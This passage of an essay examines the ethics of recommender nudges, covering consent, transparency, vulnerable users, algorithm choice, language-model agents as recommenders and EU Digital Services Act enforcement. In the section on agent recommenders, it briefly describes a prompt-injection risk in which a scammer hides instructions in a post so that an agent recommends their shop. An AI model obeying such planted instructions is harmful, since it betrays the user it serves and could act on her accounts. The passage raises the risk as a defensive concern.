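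Hausman and Welch argue that exploiting flaws in people's judgment aims to replace their judgment with someone else's. This objection only partly applies to a nudge toward a stated value, because the woman herself judged that she should eat less meat. But she never agreed to the family pictures. Her request authorises helping her eat less meat only by means she would expect or accept.

Accepting terms of service does not amount to consenting to hidden manipulation. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy one encounters would take 244 hours a year. She also argues that agreeing to share data is different from agreeing to be deceived, so even a user who had read the policy would not have consented to the manipulation.

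### Announcing the nudge

A company can test a nudge by asking whether it would still work if users knew about it, and whether they would accept it. Bovens and Yeung both imagine a cafeteria sign explaining that many customers want to eat healthily but find it difficult, so the healthier food comes first. Both expect the sign to weaken the nudge, and Bovens says such techniques "work best in the dark".

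He gives the example of people who add an expensive radio when they buy a car but would never pay the same price for it the next day. When someone points this out, they try to be more consistent. This shows that some influences depend on people not noticing them, but a nudge toward a stated value needn't. If the app displays "You asked for less meat, so these come first", the message reminds the woman of her own reason for choosing lentils.

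Bovens thinks a government should do more than announce that it uses nudges, because it could equally announce that it puts subliminal images in television programmes. He calls such an announcement *type* transparency, because it discloses only the kind of method. He also wants *token* transparency, which means that a watchful person could in principle detect each use of the method. Subliminal images fail this requirement because viewers can't see them, whereas cafeteria customers can see that the fruit comes first.

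By this standard, a personalised feed is closer to the subliminal image, because the user sees only one order and cannot know what she would have seen without the nudge. The platform can correct this by labelling the items it has moved and adding a button that shows the original order.

The table applies the two questions to four announcements. The answers are guesses, which a platform could check.

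| Announcement | Would the steering still work? | Would users accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| "You asked for less meat, so meatless recipes come first." | Probably | Probably |
| "You seem lonely, so we are using family photos to sell you on lentils." | Probably less well | Probably not |
| "We rank recipes by how likely you are to click on them." | Probably | Some would, but others would want an alternative |
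| "We rank news to make you favour the candidates we support." | Probably less well | Mostly those who already agree |

Yeung discusses a similar notice, which would let unhappy users leave. But most people wouldn't read it, and some would find the service hard to give up, so continued use is poor evidence of acceptance. A platform would learn more by showing a clear label to a random group of users and counting how many turn the nudge off, provided they can do it with one tap.

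The publicity test can rule out a nudge, but passing it doesn't make a nudge right. A compulsive gambler might happily accept an openly advertised stream of betting tips.

### Steering people for the benefit of others

Suppose the company puts lentil stew first to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, but the user has never said she cares about emissions. The argument from stated values no longer applies, so the company needs another justification, such as the harm emissions do to other people. Hausman and Welch allow for such a justification when they say that the rights and interests of others limit how far people may direct their own lives.

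A nudge can be justified both because it helps the person nudged and because it helps others. Hausman mentions the words "Look right" painted on London streets, which protect tourists and also spare Londoners the costs of accidents. But a company shouldn't tell a user that a nudge is for her own good if its real purpose is to help someone else. She may judge the two purposes differently, and she can't do that if the company hides one.

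In *Social influence for societal interest*, Fabbri (2022) suggests that a platform could show public health information to users who are likely to encounter false claims about vaccines. He recognises that this could be paternalistic, because it puts the designer's ethical views above what the user wants. Drawing on the philosopher Luciano Floridi, he proposes asking users first whether they want such content alongside their usual recommendations.

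Asking users for consent is a good answer to the charge of paternalism, but it does little to prevent harm to others, because the people who decline may be the ones most likely to pass on false claims. To protect third parties, a platform needs a limit that applies whether or not a user agrees. Such a limit requires better evidence of harm than an optional nudge does, and the platform should choose the mildest one that works.

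A company also needs the authority to impose the limit. Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* describes critics' fear that nudging gives governments "alien control", meaning power that citizens can't control. Bovens accepts that voters may give a government a mandate to nudge, but wants every nudge to be detectable so that people in the minority can protect themselves. A company has no voters to give it a mandate. It can still refuse on its own authority to promote fake cancer cures, much as a newsagent can refuse to stock a magazine full of them. But if it steers millions of people toward its own view on immigration, it claims a power over public life that nobody gave it. A law or a rule that users had approved would be a better basis for limits on contested subjects.

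### A man who has given up gambling

A recovering gambler asks a video app never to show him betting content. This is one of the easiest requests to justify, even though removing the clips goes beyond a nudge. Bovens sees little wrong with people constraining themselves, and he sets aside the view that a drinker ought to keep liquor at home and learn to resist it. Removing the betting clips would likewise spare the gambler from having to resist them.

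If he tries to lift the block during a bad evening, the right response is harder to decide. The app could offer him a waiting period of, say, three days before lifting it. Hausman and Welch regard cooling-off periods as one of the less troubling kinds of nudge, because they counteract impulsive decisions without pushing people toward a particular option. The app should also use its knowledge of his gambling only to maintain the block. A company that sold this information to bookmakers would be exploiting the weakness he had asked it to protect him from.

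If he never asks, the app might try to infer whether he has a problem. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 users are problem gamblers, and a classifier correctly flags 80 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of everyone else. It flags 16 problem gamblers and 49 other people, so about three-quarters of those it flags don't have a problem. The classifier is too unreliable to justify imposing a block, but it could justify offering one privately, without calling anyone an addict. The app could also stop recommending betting clips to the users it flagged, since those who want them could still search.

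### A user who wants only her own side's news

Suppose a voter asks for news only from outlets that share her politics. Steering her toward other views would go against the value she has stated. But Seddik warns in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of AI and Recommender Systems* that personalised news can lead people to avoid opposing views, which she considers a threat to democracy. Seddik suggests that nudges could help readers make better-informed decisions.

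If the platform quietly adds opposing articles, it fails the publicity test. The honest announcement would be, "You asked for your own side's news, but we think you need the other side's." Many users would resent this and have good reason to distrust the platform's other promises. One person reading only her own side's news also does too little measurable harm to justify overriding her choice. She can find other views elsewhere, and adults have always been free to buy only one newspaper.

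But her request may conflict with something else she wants. If she has also asked to be well informed, the platform can point out the conflict and offer her one major story a day from outside her usual sources. She could accept, refuse or choose the outlets herself. This is close to Fabbri's proposal and suits this case because the choice is mainly about her own reading.

Her request doesn't exempt her feed from rules that protect others. The platform should still limit abuse of political opponents and, under an openly announced rule, show every user the correct date of an election. Neither requires it to change her mind about politics.

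### A teenager

When a fourteen-year-old asks for more videos about losing weight, her request carries less authority than an adult's, even if she means it and would accept a label explaining why she was seeing them. She has less experience of what such videos might do to her, and her judgment and impulse control are still developing.

There is some evidence that feeds can make such interests dangerous. Machidon cites a 2023 Amnesty International study in which TikTok recommended a disproportionate amount of distressing content, including material that romanticised eating disorders and self-harm, to users who showed an interest in mental health. He also discusses Molly Russell, a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after long exposure to self-harm content on Instagram. Her case shows how serious the harm can be, though one case can't show how often feeds contribute to it. *Online Manipulation*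 (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) includes advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers among its cases of troubling influence.

Paternalism is much easier to justify when the user is a child, because most people accept that adults may protect children from choices they aren't ready to make. If a teenager asks for videos that encourage extreme dieting, the platform should refuse to recommend them, however she words her request, and offer reliable information about food and health instead. But it shouldn't give her parents control of the whole feed, because she may need information about abuse at home, her sexuality or an eating disorder that she isn't ready to discuss with them.

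Within those limits, the platform should follow her requests and explain what each one does. The concern about self-command applies to her more than to most adults, because she is still learning to manage her attention. The platform could give her more control each year, so that she doesn't first encounter an unrestricted feed at eighteen.

### A user who changes her mind at midnight

Suppose a user asks a video app on Sunday afternoon to stop her feed at midnight, but at midnight on Tuesday she wants to keep watching. She is in the same position as Mary with the mousse, and on Hausman's account the app can't resolve the conflict by finding out which preference is really hers. It can rely on the rule of thumb that sleep is good for people, but that rule has exceptions, and the app doesn't know whether she has work in the morning, is on holiday, or is awake with a sick child.

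The app should stop the feed at midnight, because the user asked it to and the interruption is minor. It could then say, "You asked to stop at midnight", and let her continue after a thirty-second pause. The pause gives her time to reconsider without making the decision for her. The app shouldn't use what it knows about her to make her feel guilty, or tempt her with a preview of the next video.

She needs less protection from herself than the gambler does, because one late night usually does little damage, while one relapse could cost him his savings. A three-day wait would be out of proportion for her, though she could still choose a firmer lock if she wanted one.

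If she continues past the stop on 25 nights out of 30, the app should ask her about it in the afternoon, for the same reason that it shouldn't ask someone about gossip during a gossip clip. If she was usually glad to have stayed up, it should offer to remove the stop. If she usually wasn't, it could offer a lock that she can't open until morning.

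## Who sets the objective, and what moves platforms to change it

A video app that stops a user's feed at midnight, at her request, loses the chance to show her ads until 1 a.m. Whether the company offers that setting depends on who chooses the ranking objective and what they stand to gain. On most large platforms, the company chooses the objective. Alternatively, users could pick among several algorithms, software acting on a user's behalf could re-rank her feed, or public bodies could set duties and limits.

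| Who chooses | Whose values enter | Who bears the cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | Its managers', within what investors and advertisers accept | Users and third parties, when engagement and benefit diverge | The company keeps a harmful objective because it earns more |
| Users, from a menu | Each user's, as far as the menu allows | Users, who have to compare algorithms | Few people choose, or they can't tell which algorithm serves them |
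| An agent working for the user | Each user's, as the agent understands them | Whoever pays for the agent | The agent serves whoever funds it, or platforms block it |
| Public bodies | Legislators' and regulators' | Companies, and users who liked the old feed | Rules arrive late, are too vague, or suit those in power |

The company knows the most because it can test a new ranking on millions of people. It can then apply that ranking to everyone, including those who never open a settings page. Outsiders rarely learn the results of these tests.

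*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) describes the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of content related to sadness and suicide. According to an internal TikTok review reported by Bloomberg, he was in a control group of about 10 percent of users, from whom the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Nobody can say whether those changes would have helped him. A company needs control groups to learn whether a change works, but it has much less reason to put teenagers in one when it already expects the change to protect them. An outside body could have insisted that TikTok leave teenagers out of the control group.

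### Letting people pick the algorithm

In 1997 Paul Resnick and Hal Varian imagined online shops and recommenders as separate businesses, with each shopper choosing the recommender that suited her. In 2020 Francis Fukuyama and colleagues proposed something similar for large platforms. They called it *middleware*, independent software that sits between a platform and its users and does the ranking.

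This helps people only if they can recognise which algorithm serves them. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) tested whether they can, using lotteries because a researcher can calculate roughly what a lottery is worth to a particular person. The analysis covers 284 Americans who took part online in July 2024. Each first named the guaranteed sum they would value as much as a 50-50 chance of $10. Someone who says $5 is neutral about risk, and someone who says less dislikes it.

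Participants then made 20 choices, each from an ordered list of ten lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10 with varying probabilities. For ten rounds, an algorithm ranked the lotteries purely by their value to that person. For the other ten, a "platform" algorithm ranked them by

value to the user − expected cost to the platform

with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a cautious participant would be equally happy with a sure $5 and a risky lottery that pays $6 on average. The first algorithm ranks them equally, while the platform algorithm puts the sure $5 first because it is cheaper to provide. Participants weren't told how either algorithm worked. They saw only the names "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2".

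| | User's algorithm | Platform's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the first lottery on the list | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| Average payout of the chosen lottery* | $6.00 | $5.30 |
| Sure sum worth as much as the chosen lottery* | $6.00 | $5.40 |
| Time per choice | 17.9 seconds | 18.1 seconds |

*Estimates for someone neutral about risk, to the nearest ten cents.

People noticed that something had changed, since they looked further down the platform's list, but they still ended up with worse lotteries.

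Next, everyone received $1 and a slider that set their chance of getting each algorithm for ten more rounds. Leaving the slider at 50-50 was free, and moving it in either direction cost 2 cents per percentage point. Counting payments for the worse algorithm as negative, people paid an average of 14 cents for the better one, enough to raise their chance of getting it from 50 to 57 percent. The amount they stood to gain, their time savings, their attitude to risk and the order in which they saw the algorithms together explained only about 3 percent of the variation in what they paid.

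Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers, but the experiment's pricing makes this hard to judge. Only one of the last ten rounds could pay out, so having the better algorithm rather than the worse one was worth about 57 cents to a risk-neutral participant. Moving from a 50 percent chance of getting it to certainty was worth half that, about 29 cents, but cost $1. As Schleef points out, participants maximised their earnings by leaving the slider in the middle, which was free. Even someone who had correctly identified the better algorithm therefore had no financial reason to pay for it. The experiment shows that people misjudged what the improvement was worth, but not how many would have picked the right algorithm from a free menu.

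A free menu would be closer to Bluesky's custom feeds. Users can read a description of each feed and try it for months, but they can't calculate what a post is worth to them. Schleef expects real shops to be harder than the lotteries, because products also differ in price and features.

Schleef also suggests that platforms could charge for better recommendations. This would give them a reason to build a better algorithm, but also a reason to keep the free one bad enough that people pay for the better one. Neither a fee nor a menu of options would protect third parties.

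### An agent that ranks for the user

Lazar and colleagues say that middleware has largely stalled because platforms won't share their behavioural data, citing competition and data-protection law. They propose building the recommender as a *language-model agent*, a program in which a language model decides what to do next and can use tools such as a web browser. The model can read a post and compare it with what a user says she wants, so it needs far less data about other people's clicks.

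The agent would keep a description of the user's preferences that she can read and correct, and a record of what it has already shown her. It would search the web for new items and rank them for her. It could also follow her friends on Bluesky, Threads and Mastodon and put their posts in one feed, so she wouldn't have to join whichever platform most of them use.

Lazar and colleagues want an agent that works from written preferences because it could avoid four problems with today's recommenders. These systems depend on mass surveillance. They favour the largest companies, because more users bring more data, which improves the recommendations and attracts more users. They infer what people want from behaviour alone, and they weaken people's control over their own attention.

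Their paper argues for building such agents but doesn't report a test of one. The small trials of Bonsai and Compass tested only parts of the idea.

Running an agent also costs money. Suppose the model costs a tenth of a cent per post it reads. An agent that reads 2,000 posts a day to choose the best 200 then costs $60 a month. If a cheaper filter first cuts the 2,000 to 400, the agent's cost falls to $12. Lazar and colleagues suggest a two-stage design like this and expect computing costs to keep falling.

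How a recommender is funded affects what its maker has reason to optimise. Lazar and colleagues warn that if only the large platforms develop these recommenders, they will probably inherit the same incentives. The maker of an agent funded by advertising earns more when users spend longer with it, and a maker that takes commission from shops has a reason to rank those shops first. Even an agent funded by subscriptions could end up encouraging habitual use if its maker finds that daily users are the most likely to renew. A user would have more protection if she could take her written preferences to a competing agent, because the maker would then risk losing her.

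Security is another weakness. A scammer could hide instructions in a post that make any agent reading it recommend their shop. Lazar and colleagues call such attacks a serious threat but not clearly worse than the current situation. That seems too optimistic for an agent that can act on the user's accounts, since an ordinary recommender can only show them a bad post.

Even a faithful agent serves only its user, so it doesn't protect third parties either. Lazar and colleagues say that agents could take account of collective risks, but a user who controls her agent's instructions can delete any instruction to do so.

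### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) places three kinds of duty on recommenders in the European Union:

- **Disclosure (Article 27).** An online platform must explain the main parameters of its recommender in its terms and conditions. It must give the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If it offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them easily, in the part of the app where the ranked items appear.
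- **An option without profiling (Article 38).** Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use *profiling*, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's interests or behaviour.
- **Systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35).** At least once a year, the same large services must assess risks to, among other things, fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and people's mental well-being. They must consider how their recommenders affect these risks and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them, which can include changing the recommender.

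The disclosure duty doesn't expressly require the numerical weights. In the invented feed, where a click counts 1 and a like 2, the operator could truthfully write that replies count for more than likes because conversation matters. A user couldn't tell from this statement whether a reply counts 2.1, which puts the comic clip first, or 10, which puts the political quarrel first.

The option without profiling limits the data a ranking may use but not the objective it optimises. A chronological feed meets the requirement, but so does a list of the posts that attract the most clicks nationwide.

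The duty to reduce systemic risks applies to the objective a recommender system optimises. It works like a constraint, but with no acceptable level of risk set in advance. The company measures the risk and proposes a remedy, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether the remedy is good enough. The rule can therefore cover harms that legislators didn't foresee, but a company can't know beforehand which remedies the Commission will accept.

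### Where enforcement stood in November 2026

The Commission applied this duty to recommenders several times in 2026. In February it objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and "highly personalised recommender system" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram (Fakti.bg, *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*).

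On 6 November it turned to how TikTok ranks videos in its For You feed. Martin reports that officials told journalists no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender before. The officials had deliberately looked at lawful videos that TikTok's rules allow, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, which may be harmless individually but harmful when someone watches hundreds of them. They found that tapping "Not interested" stops working after a while, much as later viewing can outweigh a user's request to see less gossip.

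The Commission wants TikTok to base its recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, instead of on signals such as viewing time. Enforcement of the law would then favour stated over revealed preferences. This would help a user who keeps watching videos she has asked not to see, but not a teenager who asks for dieting videos.

These findings are preliminary, so the companies can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission decides. A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of annual worldwide revenue. Stokel-Walker reports that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

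### Proposals for children's feeds and for an off switch

The Commission has also proposed two new laws. Neither is in force, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on them.

The EU KIDS Act, from September 2026, would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act Would Restrict Social Media Platforms' Access To Children* adds that minors would get recommenders they can control, tune and reset. The word "solely" could leave a large gap. In the invented feed, giving predicted survey answers a weight of 0.1 left the posts in the same order as engagement alone, but its operator would no longer be relying solely on engagement. A rule that required users' explicit requests to have a lasting effect would be harder to evade. The Commission's guidelines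 on minors already recommend this for user feedback, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute.

The second proposal, the Digital Fairness Act of 11 November, is mainly a consumer law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty obligations for digital services. Users could, for example, turn off infinite scroll and autoplay. That would make it easier to stop scrolling but wouldn't change which posts come first. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, find many valuable ideas in the text but question its scope, its coherence and whether it can protect people effectively.

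Some members of the European Parliament object that users would have to find the switch themselves. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that the Social Democratic group wants non-personalised recommendations as the default, with addictive features only for those who agree to them. Since few people adjust their settings, an off switch would probably change few feeds. Reversing the default would protect far more people, but some would keep a feed they like less because they never switched back. Platforms would have a strong incentive to remind them to switch, so the reminders would need rules too.

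In the United States, some states regulate children's feeds. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, require a parent's consent before a platform shows a minor an "addictive feed", which broadly means one that selects posts using information about the user or their device. Posts from accounts the child follows are exempt. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of the California law, though it left individual companies free to bring their own challenges. That same month New York's attorney general proposed rules, and the state's restrictions take effect 180 days after she finalises them. Like the EU's option without profiling, these laws restrict the data platforms can use to rank posts but don't regulate what the ranking optimises for.

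States can also change feeds by suing. TikTok recently settled a case in Alabama, but Commission officials told Martin and other reporters that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case.

### When a better objective pays

A company loses money by switching to a better objective if people then spend less time on the platform and few of them would have quit under the old objective. It may gain money if the old ranking was slowly driving people away.

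Suppose a platform gains no new users, its existing users spend 30 minutes a day on it, and 3 percent of them leave each month. A better ranking cuts daily use to 27 minutes but reduces departures to 2 percent a month.

| Compared with the old ranking | Total daily use under the better ranking |
|---|---|
| At the start | 10% lower |
| After 3 months | 7% lower |
| After 11 months | About 1% higher |
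| After 24 months | 15% higher |

Even after daily use passes its old level, the company does not make up the minutes it lost at first until about the end of the second year. A three-month test would make the better ranking look like a mistake. If users had nowhere else to go, so that 2 percent left each month under either ranking, the company would never make up the lost minutes. The long-run profit case for the better ranking is therefore weakest where users have the fewest alternatives.

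Competition can also put the first company to change at a disadvantage. If TikTok alone made its feed easier to leave, its users might spend some of the time they saved on Instagram. A rule that covers every large platform reduces this risk, and it can make a change commercially viable even if no company would make it alone.

Penalties also affect whether a company will change its ranking. If a milder ranking cost a company 2 percent of its revenue every year, the Digital Services Act's maximum fine of 6 percent of annual revenue would equal only three years of that cost, and the company might expect a smaller fine or none. But the Act also allows daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily revenue for failing to comply with a decision. At the maximum rate, continuing to refuse would cost two and a half times as much as complying.

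Most of the evidence that better objectives benefit platforms commercially comes from companies such as Meta, Kuaishou and YouTube, which choose which results to publish. Outside experiments have had more mixed results. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, time on Facebook fell and time on X rose. The readers who said they would pay more for recommendations that matched their ideals did not have to pay. Schleef's participants did spend real money, though very little, on a better algorithm for lotteries.

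None of these outside experiments followed people for a year after a whole platform changed its objective, so they can't show whether trust builds too slowly for a short test to detect. Regulators can see more than outside researchers. The Commission obtained TikTok's internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. It keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, but this also prevents other researchers from checking them.

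Article 40 of the Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. They could ask for the results of any long-running test in which a random group kept an older ranking, including how many people in each group were still using the service a year later.
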